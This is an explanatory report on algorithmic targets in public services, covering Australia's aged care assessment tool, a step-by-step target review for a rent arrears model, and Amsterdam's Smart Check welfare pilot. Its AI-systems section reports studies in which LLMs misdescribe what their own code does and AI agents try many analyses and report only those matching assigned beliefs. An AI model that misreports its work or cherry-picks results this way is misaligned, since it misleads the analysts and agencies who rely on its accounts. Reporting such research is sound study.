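In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. Official guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025).

Just before the launch, the department prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Officials were to explain that the new rules prescribed the criteria for each level and did not allow assessors to choose a different level. The override button stayed in the software, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor how often they used it.

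Greg Pugh, a senior official, defended the change at the Senate hearing. He said that under the old programme, people with similar clinical needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of packages at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60 percent in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds.

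The regional figures are the better evidence. The gap is large enough to suggest that assessors were applying different standards, though differences in age and health might explain part of it. The unspent money is harder to interpret because people may also leave funds unused when they can't find a provider.

A fixed algorithm solves part of this problem because the same answers always produce the same level. Two assessors can still answer differently about the same person, especially if one visits and the other telephones. Consistent results can also be wrong. The Inspector-General objects that the algorithm assigns a funding level without first working out which services a person needs and what they would cost. The department emphasises giving people with similar needs an equal share of limited funds, but an algorithm could do that and still leave all of them with too little care.

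### Complaints and requests for review

An older person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. The department told the Senate hearing, held in the first half of 2026, that it had registered about 800 requests for review since November. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13 percent.

A later count in Aged Care Guide, from before the Senate voted on the override in July, had different results. Reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Another 215 requests had been withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside the decision in 24 percent of all requests, or 59 percent if the withdrawn requests and those without legal standing are excluded. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, so neither percentage is an error rate for the whole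 system.

At Senate estimates in June, Pugh said assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since November and only 0.5 percent of people, about 1,060, had requested a review. He added that assessors complained less about the results than about being unable to change them, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. The low number of requests is weak evidence that the results are right. The Inspector-General warns that formal complaints are a heavy burden for people who are frail or lack support, and many people may not know what level they should have received.

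In one disputed case that Pocock described to the Senate, a man with severely impaired vision could walk to the toilet because he knew the layout of his house. The algorithm classified him as mobile and continent and placed him at level 2, worth A$16,034 a year. But he could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking, and Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4, worth A$29,696. The man's daughter used her long service leave to move in with him while he waited for a reassessment.

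This is a senator's account, and the man's clinical notes are not public. His assessor may not have recorded how little he could see, in which case correcting the form might have solved the problem. Or the assessor may have recorded it and the algorithm gave it too little weight. The second explanation would fit what the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned ministers in a letter on 1 April, that the system did not adequately recognise sensory impairment or frailty.

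The Inspector-General describes a similar problem with dementia. The algorithm uses physical abilities early on, so a person who can shower and dress may be on the way to a low funding level before their cognitive problems are counted. That person may still be unsafe in the shower without someone watching. The Inspector-General had heard many such accounts but did not measure how common they were.

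According to an expert critique in Aged Care Insite, no study had examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. The critique also argued that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines their results. But some errors may cancel out, so only a comparison with outcomes could show how accurate the final result is.

### Parliament and the official inquiries

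In February 2026, an independent MP asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison is with Robodebt, but Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that Robodebt sent out notices without anyone looking at individual cases, while an aged care assessor still interviews each person.

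The opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override. The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and it would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The Senate passed it on 2 July with support from several parties. It later stalled when the government moved to shut down debate, as Aged Care Insite reports.

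On the day of the Senate vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a narrower change that would let assessment organisations refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The Inspector-General judged that this fell well short of letting clinicians decide, and recommended a full override by the end of 2026.

In a report on the tool published on 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission. One was that agencies should explain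 automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to challenge them and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. The other was that a watchdog should monitor such decisions.

The Ombudsman noted that the department had held its trials and consultations before the tool and the law took their current form. Its investigators did not check whether people's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the criticism concerns how the department ran and explained the system, not whether the classification is sound.

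The report recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation without accepting it and pointed to its planned referral process for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to open in January 2027.

In November, a Senate committee's interim report also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for pushing people into hospital or residential care too early. Long waits have other causes, including a shortage of funded places. On 31 March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place after their assessment.

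The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The 2026–27 budget set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms.

### What an override would change

An override would help most when an assessor knows something important about a person that the algorithm does not use or gives too little weight. With an override, the assessor of the man with impaired vision could have raised his funding level that day, without making him wait for a reassessment. He would not have moved up the queue unless the assessor could also override his priority.

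An override would fix the problem much less completely if the classification were wrong for a whole group. Suppose the algorithm places 1,000 people with dementia at level 3 because they can wash and dress themselves, when they need the supervision that level 5 would pay for. Assessors override the result for 400 of them. The other 600 remain at level 3, perhaps because their assessors spoke to them only by telephone or were reluctant to contradict the tool. People with the same needs would again receive different amounts depending on who assessed them, which is what the government wanted to prevent.

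Moving 400 people from level 3 to level 5 would cost about A$7.1 million a year at the launch rates. The same money would pay for about 323 places at level 3, so without a larger budget, other people would wait longer. Correcting the classification would help all 1,000 people but cost about A$17.7 million.

Overrides are also unlikely to correct levels that are too high. An assessor has little reason to take money away from someone they have just met, and a person who receives too much is unlikely to ask for a review. If assessors mostly adjusted results upwards, spending would rise even if the algorithm were right on average. The department could limit this by requiring written reasons and having a second assessor check a sample of overrides.

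The exceptional-circumstances route may suit rare cases better than common ones. The 1,000 people with dementia would not be exceptional, because the algorithm would make the same mistake about each of them. If their assessors referred every case, the department would have to make hundreds of similar decisions. If it told assessors to refer only unusual cases, most of the group would stay at level 3.

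The independent review could look for such a group in existing records. Until late 2025, official guidance let assessors adjust the tool's results. If the department kept records of those adjustments, reviewers could check whether assessors had repeatedly raised the level for people with dementia or poor eyesight. They could then have clinicians assess a sample of these people without seeing the algorithm's results, and compare the clinicians' assessments with those results.

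## Testing the target before deployment

Australia's independent review will report more than a year after the algorithm began to set people's funding. An agency can do much of the review's work before anyone's support depends on a score, by testing a model on old records and finding out what later happened to the people in them.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, explains how health organisations can test an algorithm's target. It draws on work with dozens of insurers, health providers, technology companies and regulators. An organisation lists its algorithms, screens each one for bias, retrains or suspends the biased ones, and sets up regular audits. In the team's experience, bias came more often from predicting the wrong thing than from predicting the right thing poorly for some group. No automated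 check can detect a wrong target, because a person first has to say what the algorithm should predict. Coston and four co-authors published a validity framework in 2022 for judging whether a model, and the tests of it, measure the intended quantity.

A target review based on both works could have six steps:

| Step | Who does it | What they need | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the goal | Managers, caseworkers, past applicants | The law or policy behind the programme | They cannot agree whom it is for |
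| List possible outcomes | Data team, caseworkers | A list of records, including other agencies' | No record covers the main harm |
| Trace each record | An analyst, the staff who make the record | Forms, dates, a history of past help | An unknown number of the intended people are missing |
| Compare scores with need | An analyst who did not build the model | A separate measure of need for a random sample | People with the same score differ clearly in need |
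| Retrain on other outcomes | The model's developers | The same files and features | Every label leaves a large gap |
| Examine who changes places | Caseworkers, past applicants | Full files without scores | The people who lose places need help more than those who gain them |

Suppose the city with the rent arrears fund does this review before approving its model. It has files on 10,000 tenants who fell into arrears over five years, about 2,000 from each year.

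### Write the goal without naming a variable

The managers' first draft says that the fund should "reduce admissions to the shelter". That wording would settle the choice of label before anyone had discussed it. Past applicants object that a family sleeping on a relative's floor has lost its home too. The council wanted the fund to keep people in their homes, so the group writes that it is for households that would otherwise have to leave within a year and would have no other home of their own. If the council had created the fund to save money on the shelter, the managers' draft would be right and the register would be a good label.

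The word "otherwise" means the city must predict what would happen without help. If the council wanted to save as many homes as possible, the city would instead have to rank households by how much a payment would help them. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), a framework for automated decision systems, recommends that organisations compare the two rankings. The city can't do this yet because it has no evidence of how much a payment helps different households, so the group records this as a question to study later.

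When nobody can state the goal, it helps to ask what decision the model will inform. In an example from the playbook, the head of a health team says only that a tool predicts "risk". The reviewer learns from the developer's promotional material that the tool predicts the next year's medical costs. After asking more questions, the reviewer learns that the team uses it to find patients whose health is likely to get worse, so that they can get extra care.

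If the managers, caseworkers and past applicants still disagree about the goal, the city should stop here, because reviewers could not tell later whether the model had made a mistake or had followed a definition that some of them rejected.

### List the outcomes the model could predict

The data team and the caseworkers then look for every type of record that might show whether a household lost its home. They find four: shelter stays, court eviction orders, new applications for housing help, and benefit records that show a move into another tenant's home.

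In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest writing the ideal target beside the variable that the algorithm predicts. In one of their health care examples, clinics want to know which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but their scheduling tools predict any missed appointment, including those of patients who had no way to get there. In another, a tool meant to predict new cases of heart or kidney failure instead predicts whether a diagnosis code will appear in a bill, which depends partly on the patient's doctor and insurance. This comparison takes little time and doesn't require access to the model's code.

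The list should include outcomes that the city does not yet record. If none of the four records had covered families who move in with relatives, the city would have had to collect new data or give up on training a model.

### Ask how each outcome came to be recorded

An analyst sits down with the staff who make each record and follows a few cases from the event to the database.

| Outcome | How it enters the records | Whom it misses |
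|---|---|---|
| Shelter stay | Night staff register the household | Families who stay with relatives, and people turned away when the shelter is full |
| Eviction order | A landlord goes to court | Tenants who leave after a warning |
| New application for help | The household applies | People who have given up on the city |
| Move into another tenant's home | The household or a social worker reports it | Families who report nothing and have no social worker |

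Many people who keep their homes also submit new applications, so the group drops this outcome. The other three outcomes each miss different people, so combining them is worth trying.

The analyst also works through the five sources of error that Guerdan and colleagues describe in *Ground(less) Truth*. Decision dependency could be a problem here, because the housing office gave hardship grants to 900 of the 8,000 tenants in the first four years of files. The developers therefore train on the other 7,100, which works only if the files contain the facts that staff used to choose whom to help. The city keeps the fifth year's files for testing, because the office had no money for grants that year and the files show what happened to tenants without help.

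Staff had always given a grant to tenants with a newborn baby, so the 7,100 files contain no such families. The fifth year has only 30, too few to train on, so the city decides that caseworkers will assess these families without a score.

The analyst should also check that the people in the files resemble the people who will apply. These files cover tenants whose landlords reported them, but anyone in arrears can apply to the fund, including people who rent a room informally.

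### Compare the scores with a separate measure of need

The city next needs a measure of home loss that does not come from the records it used as labels. It draws a random sample of 1,000 households from the fifth year, and staff ask each one where it was living a year after it fell into arrears. People who lost their homes are harder to find, so staff also visit old addresses and contact relatives. Otherwise, the survey would miss many of the same families that the register misses. Suppose staff trace every household and find that 80 entered the shelter, 70 moved in with relatives and 850 kept their homes.

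The playbook recommends a chart with the model's score along the bottom, the measure of need up the side, and a separate line for each group. People with the same score should have the same need, so the lines should coincide. The table gives the same information for the city's shelter model.

| Place in the ranking | Entered the shelter: families with children | Entered the shelter: other households | Lost their home: families with children | Lost their home: other households |
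|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 55% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| Second tenth | 15% | 15% | 55% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 1% | 1% | 9% | 3% |

The model is well calibrated for shelter stays. But families in the second tenth lost their homes almost as often as other households in the top tenth, and the fund can help only the top tenth. The second tenth contains 60 families and 40 other households, and a 30-percentage-point gap between groups of this size would rarely arise by chance.

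Before the survey, the city should decide how large a gap would stop the project. Otherwise the developers, who have already spent months on the model, may decide that whatever gap they find is acceptable. With a limit of 10 points, the shelter model would fail.

A telephone survey is also flawed, since some people will be too ashamed to say they lost their home. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore advise using several measures of need. For a hospital's emergency department, they asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then worked out how to identify those conditions in patients' records. The existing triage system was much better at catching them in White patients than in Black patients.

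The type of decision also affects which mistakes matter most. In an emergency department, a first assessment is quick, so it is much worse to overlook a critically ill patient than to see a healthy one early. In the city, giving money to a household that does not need it takes a place from one that does.

### Retrain the model on other outcomes

The developers now retrain the model, changing only the labels, as researchers did with the hospital spending data. One version predicts eviction orders, and another predicts any recorded loss of a home, meaning a shelter stay, an eviction order or a reported move into another tenant's home. The table shows what happened to the 100 households that each version ranked highest among the 1,000 in the survey.

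| Label | Entered the shelter | Moved in with relatives | Kept their home | Families with children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter stay | 55 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Eviction order | 38 | 27 | 35 | 52 |
| Any recorded loss | 45 | 33 | 22 | 65 |

The shelter model finds 60 of the 150 households that lost their homes, and the model trained on any recorded loss finds 78. A perfect ranking could find at most 100.

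The developers should use the survey to choose between the labels. The shelter model might predict its own outcome best simply because shelter stays are easier to predict.

If every label had put families at a large disadvantage, the city could have collected better data. The playbook advises organisations to pause or abandon an algorithm they can't improve.

### Examine the people who change places

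When the city replaces the shelter label with one that counts any recorded loss, 38 of the 100 selected households lose their places and 38 others gain places. Of those who lose a place, 25 would have kept their homes without help, but 13 went to the shelter. Of those who gain a place, 28 moved in with relatives, three went to the shelter and seven kept their homes.

Caseworkers read all 76 files in random order, without seeing the scores or knowing which households got a place. They judge how urgently each household needed help. Past applicants discuss summaries with the names removed. Some think the shelter is far worse than a relative's flat, while others describe having to move every few weeks with small children.

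The new label finds 28 more households that moved in with relatives but 10 fewer that entered the shelter. It is the better choice unless the city considers a shelter stay more than 2.8 times as bad as moving in with relatives. The council should make that judgement, because data can't determine how much worse a shelter stay is.

The caseworkers also notice that 24 of the 30 families with children who gained a place already had a social worker, which the tables did not show. Staff in Allegheny County similarly complained that their tool gave high scores to families with a long history of using public services. The city's new model may have learned to identify families who were already in contact with city services.

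Caseworkers know little about families who never contact the city, so their approval cannot replace the survey.

### Testing whether the model predicts something it should not

The caseworkers' suspicion concerns discriminant validity, or whether a measure has picked up some other concept. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. Reviewers name one or more permitted outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the intended target, and a forbidden outcome that the model should not predict. The forbidden outcome can be a characteristic such as race or an event such as past contact with an agency. They then test whether the score predicts every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one.

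The score was built to predict only one of these outcomes, so the reviewers first calibrate it separately for each, using part of the data to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. They then measure the *loss* on the remaining data, which is larger when predictions are worse. The loss is often the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. If the calibrated probability of contact is 0.2, the loss is 0.04 when there was no contact and 0.64 when there was.

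The model passes if the evidence is strong enough to conclude that:

average loss on the forbidden outcome > average loss on each permitted outcome

If there is one permitted outcome, the reviewers subtract its loss from the forbidden outcome's loss for each person and test whether the differences tend to be positive. If there are several, they rank all the outcomes by loss for each person and test whether the forbidden outcome tends to rank worst. In both cases, they assume that the model fails until the data show otherwise, and they usually accept a 5 percent chance of passing a model that should fail.

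The city applies the test to 600 tenants from the fifth year who had received an eviction notice, using half for calibration and half for the test. The permitted outcome is recorded harm, meaning any recorded loss of a home, and the forbidden outcome is past contact with the city's social workers. The average loss is 0.18 for recorded harm and 0.15 for past contact. The model fails because its scores predict past contact more accurately than they predict recorded harm.

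Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, not as proof that the model is invalid, because a small sample may fail to show a real difference, and recommends testing more people first. If the model still fails, the developers should reconsider what it predicts instead of adjusting it until it passes. Trying one version after another makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so they should list all the versions in advance and use a stricter standard for each.

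In the city, the earlier work on the records suggests a cause. The benefit office often learns from a social worker that a family has moved in with relatives, so the same move is more likely to count as a 1 if the family has a social worker. The city pauses the project and surveys another 3,000 past tenants so that it can train a model on what they say happened. It uses its old priority categories in the meantime.

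Coston tried the test on law school admissions. Three models used applicants' test scores and university grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The ordinary model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. A version designed to hide gender also passed for gender, and a version designed to hide race still failed for race. For 91 percent of people, the ordinary model predicted race better than any of the permitted outcomes.

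She also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was another arrest within two years. The tool did not pass for race or for being under 25. The race result was close, with a p-value of 0.0255 when passing required 0.025 or less.

These results are hard to interpret because rare and very common outcomes have low losses even when the predictions use no information about individuals. In the law school data, 93 percent of people were White, so a model that gave everyone a 93 percent probability of being White would have an average squared loss of about 0.07. A model that gave everyone a 50 percent chance of above-median grades would have a loss of 0.25. Calibrating each outcome separately does not remove this difference, so even random scores could seem to predict race better than grades.

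Another measure does not depend on how common an outcome is, and a score of 0.5 on it is no better than chance. The ordinary law school model scored 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permitted outcomes, which supports the concern about race. COMPAS scored 0.70 for another arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, which is much weaker evidence that it predicts youth better than arrest.

Reviewers can account for how common each outcome is by comparing the model's loss with that of a forecast that gives everyone the same probability. Among the city's 600 tenants, 30 percent were recorded as having lost their home and 30 percent had past contact, so a forecast that gives everyone a 30 percent probability has a loss of 0.21 for both outcomes. The model's loss is 29 percent lower than this for contact but only 14 percent lower for recorded harm, so the failure is not just a result of how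 common the outcomes are.

Passing the test would not show that the permitted outcome is a good proxy. Coston notes that a model could predict arrests better than it predicts race even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. The city's original shelter model might pass with past contact as the forbidden outcome, even though the register omits nearly half of the households that lost their homes. The test also does not cover people who are missing from the data, such as defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend. And it checks only for forbidden outcomes that someone thought to name.

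### Software for comparing targets

Retraining used to be so slow that teams tried only a few labels. Software can now compare dozens in minutes, which gives reviewers more choice but could tempt them to pick whichever label is easiest to predict. Guo, Gotz and Wang tested this at the University of North Carolina in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (2026), which they presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

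The researchers recruited 48 students who had studied machine learning and gave them survey data about university students during the pandemic. They asked the participants to choose a target for a model that would identify students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered. Participants could use any one of ten yes-or-no survey answers or combine two, which made 55 possible targets. The software trained a model for each target they tried and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it finds.

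Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One of the four gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the targets by relevance to the goal, by the model's sensitivity, or by both. The combined version started with the targets that no other target beat on both measures.

Participants who had no recommendations, or a list ranked by sensitivity, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and move towards ones with higher sensitivity. Participants in all four groups rated their final choice as moderately relevant, so they did not seem to notice the difference. Displaying a relevance score largely prevented this shift. Participants using the combined version took 286 seconds on average, compared with 402 for those without recommendations, though this difference could be due to chance.

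Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might care less about sensitivity than students do. The relevance score is a more serious limitation for a target review, because the software calculates it by comparing the wording of the target with the wording of the goal. The score agreed with students' judgements about as well as the students agreed with each other, but similar wording doesn't mean that a record is complete. "Entered a homeless shelter" would probably score well as a measure of becoming homeless. The software could help the city avoid an irrelevant label, but it wouldn't show that shelter records miss families staying with relatives.

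### Targets proposed by AI systems

An analyst can now ask an AI system to write the whole model, and the system may decide what to predict and which records to use. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how well such systems handle decision dependency. They gave 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a list of variables and ten example rows, and asked for code. The tasks concerned child welfare reports, extra care for patients and job training. In each, the code was supposed to predict what would happen to people without help.

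The researchers collected 9,240 responses to prompts at seven levels of guidance. A response counted as correct if its code used an accepted method, such as training only on people who had received no help. Another AI model graded the responses, and in a sample, its grades for the code almost always matched a human author's.

| | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
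| Newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, setting described | at least 99% | at least 99% | at least 99% |

The newer models, available in September 2026, could solve the problem, and usually did once the prompt explained in ordinary language how help affected the outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. Without that explanation, they often predicted the recorded outcome as it stood. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because the data came from a famous causal inference study that may have been in the models' training data.

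In 57 percent of the newer models' child welfare responses without guidance, the explanation covered the effect of past decisions on the outcomes, but the code made no adjustment for it. Most of these responses included an explicit warning that their predictions did not show what the risk would be without intervention. A careful reader would have noticed the warning, but an analyst who saw only that the text discussed the problem might have assumed that the code had solved it.

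When the older models were given a description of the setting, 8 percent of their responses were misleading, either because they claimed to estimate the intended target when the code did not, or because the text misdescribed the code. The figure for the newer models was under 0.2 percent. Such responses may now be rare, but a single one could determine how an agency ranks thousands of people.

Reviewers therefore have to check the code itself. They should find out which column it uses as the outcome, which records it trains on, whether it gives some records more weight and how it produces each person's score. In the city, they would look for the line that removes the 900 tenants who received grants. If that line is missing, the model has learned from tenants who kept their homes because of the grants, regardless of what is written in the explanation.

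Correct code also depends on assumptions that a reviewer can't see in it. When the newer models were prompted to train only on people who had received no help, all of them wrote suitable code, but only 21 percent of the responses named an assumption behind the method. Someone who knows the housing office still has to judge whether the assumptions hold there.

The study did not test whether AI systems can recognise a poor proxy. The outcome in the health care task was medical cost, so even a response marked correct would have predicted spending instead of health need. Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts describe the intended target, the past decisions and the training records in the prompt, but have not yet tested whether this advice improves real projects.

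### Analysts who follow an AI agent's choice

Asking an analyst to approve the AI system's target may provide little protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference used an AI agent to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists had to make four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. One choice was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

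In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, without the specialists' knowledge. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across the four analytical choices, the specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the outcome measure, Zhang and Coston report a figure of 92 percent. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half said that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

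The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The main analysis found an effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Both options in this experiment were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The specialists might resist an agent that proposed an obviously bad target. The study also used one invented task, and two of its three researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the agent. But a poor proxy often looks reasonable too, and the specialists had more training in this kind of analysis than the staff of many agencies.

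An agency could ask its analysts to write down their preferred target before they use the agent. Reviewers should see the evidence for each option before they read the agent's argument. The agency should also save the agent's full record of the work, since the analysts' accounts may leave out the agent's influence.

That record also matters because reviewers may not detect selective reporting from the chosen analysis alone. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs, even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related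 fields then examined summaries of 40 reported analyses. In 31 cases, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

A reviewer who sees only one sensible target can't tell whether the agent tried 20 others and kept the one that suited its instructions. The city should therefore ask for every label the agent tried and the households each one selected. It could also run the agent twice, first telling it to prioritize people who would enter the shelter, then families who would move in with relatives. Miao and colleagues spent about $1.68 and 15 minutes on each agent's analysis, so a second run would take little time or money. If the agent selects many different households in the two runs, the council needs to choose between the two targets before the fund opens.

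## Who reviews a system and who can stop it

Amsterdam tested a welfare model on past applications, compared it with the city's own caseworkers and consulted welfare recipients before using it on live applications. The city still abandoned the model after a short pilot in 2023. It released code and documents to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. These records show what each group of reviewers noticed and who could act on it.

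### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may refer the application to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the person's home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article, reports that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

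The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application was "investigation-worthy". The 15 features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that applications with a score above 0.56 went to investigators.

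The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The label also didn't match the city's goal, stated on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch Algorithm Register, of stopping residents from receiving money they were not entitled to and running up debts. Suppose one applicant forgets to report a savings account and would later have to repay €3,000, while another leaves out a form that makes no difference to the payment. If investigators considered both applications worth their time, both get the label 1, even though only the first applicant would have ended up in debt.

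More than half of the training records had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model had therefore learned mostly from people whom someone already suspected, a problem known as selective labels.

### Reviews before the pilot

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university laboratory the city also consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations could learn caseworkers' biases, for example against an ethnic group.

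In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city to stop the project. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables, but the city went ahead with the project.

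In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives four measures of how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
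| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model's results were also almost twice as bad for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one.

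The last three measures use the label to determine who was wrongly flagged. Judging by the percentages, staff labelled about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants as worth investigating. If staff were quicker to find fault with foreigners, some of the 60 percent needed no investigation, and the model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people than the table suggests.

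The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse for the other applications. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people on the table's last measure. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

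The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What the live pilot added

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The number of investigations went up, but the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

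Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low because applications worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among new applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center and Lighthouse Reports also differ on how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results on other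 applicants.

The size of the pilot may help explain why the city found the bias results inconclusive. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is 22 percent more women than men, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Some team members had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

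The early tests had revealed the bias against migrants, and the recipients had noticed the use of age. Only the pilot showed that the reweighting might not work on new applicants and that the model did not reduce the number of investigations. Ghebreab's warning applied to the label, but the city changed the features, the weights and its handling of personal data instead. It could have had two investigators judge each application in a random sample against a written standard, and trained a new model on the results.

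The recipients and de Zwart questioned the purpose of the project more than its label. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would have required a different target and different data, because people who never apply have no application to score.

### What each reviewer can see and stop

| Reviewer | What they can see | What they can stop |
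|---|---|---|
| Developers | The data, the label and every version they tried | Their own work, if managers agree |
| Caseworkers | One person's circumstances in detail | At most, the result in a single case |
| Recipients | How the process affects people, and needs it overlooks | Usually nothing |
| Auditors | Whatever the agency gives them | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires their approval |
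| Courts | Evidence from the parties, usually after the harm | An unlawful decision or system |
| Elected officials | Mainly what staff tell them | The whole project |

In Amsterdam, the people who knew the most about the project had little power to stop it. City council members learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, although staff had been working on the model for years. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking for its vote. If elected officials are to choose the model's target, they need to hear about the project before developers have worked toward one for years.

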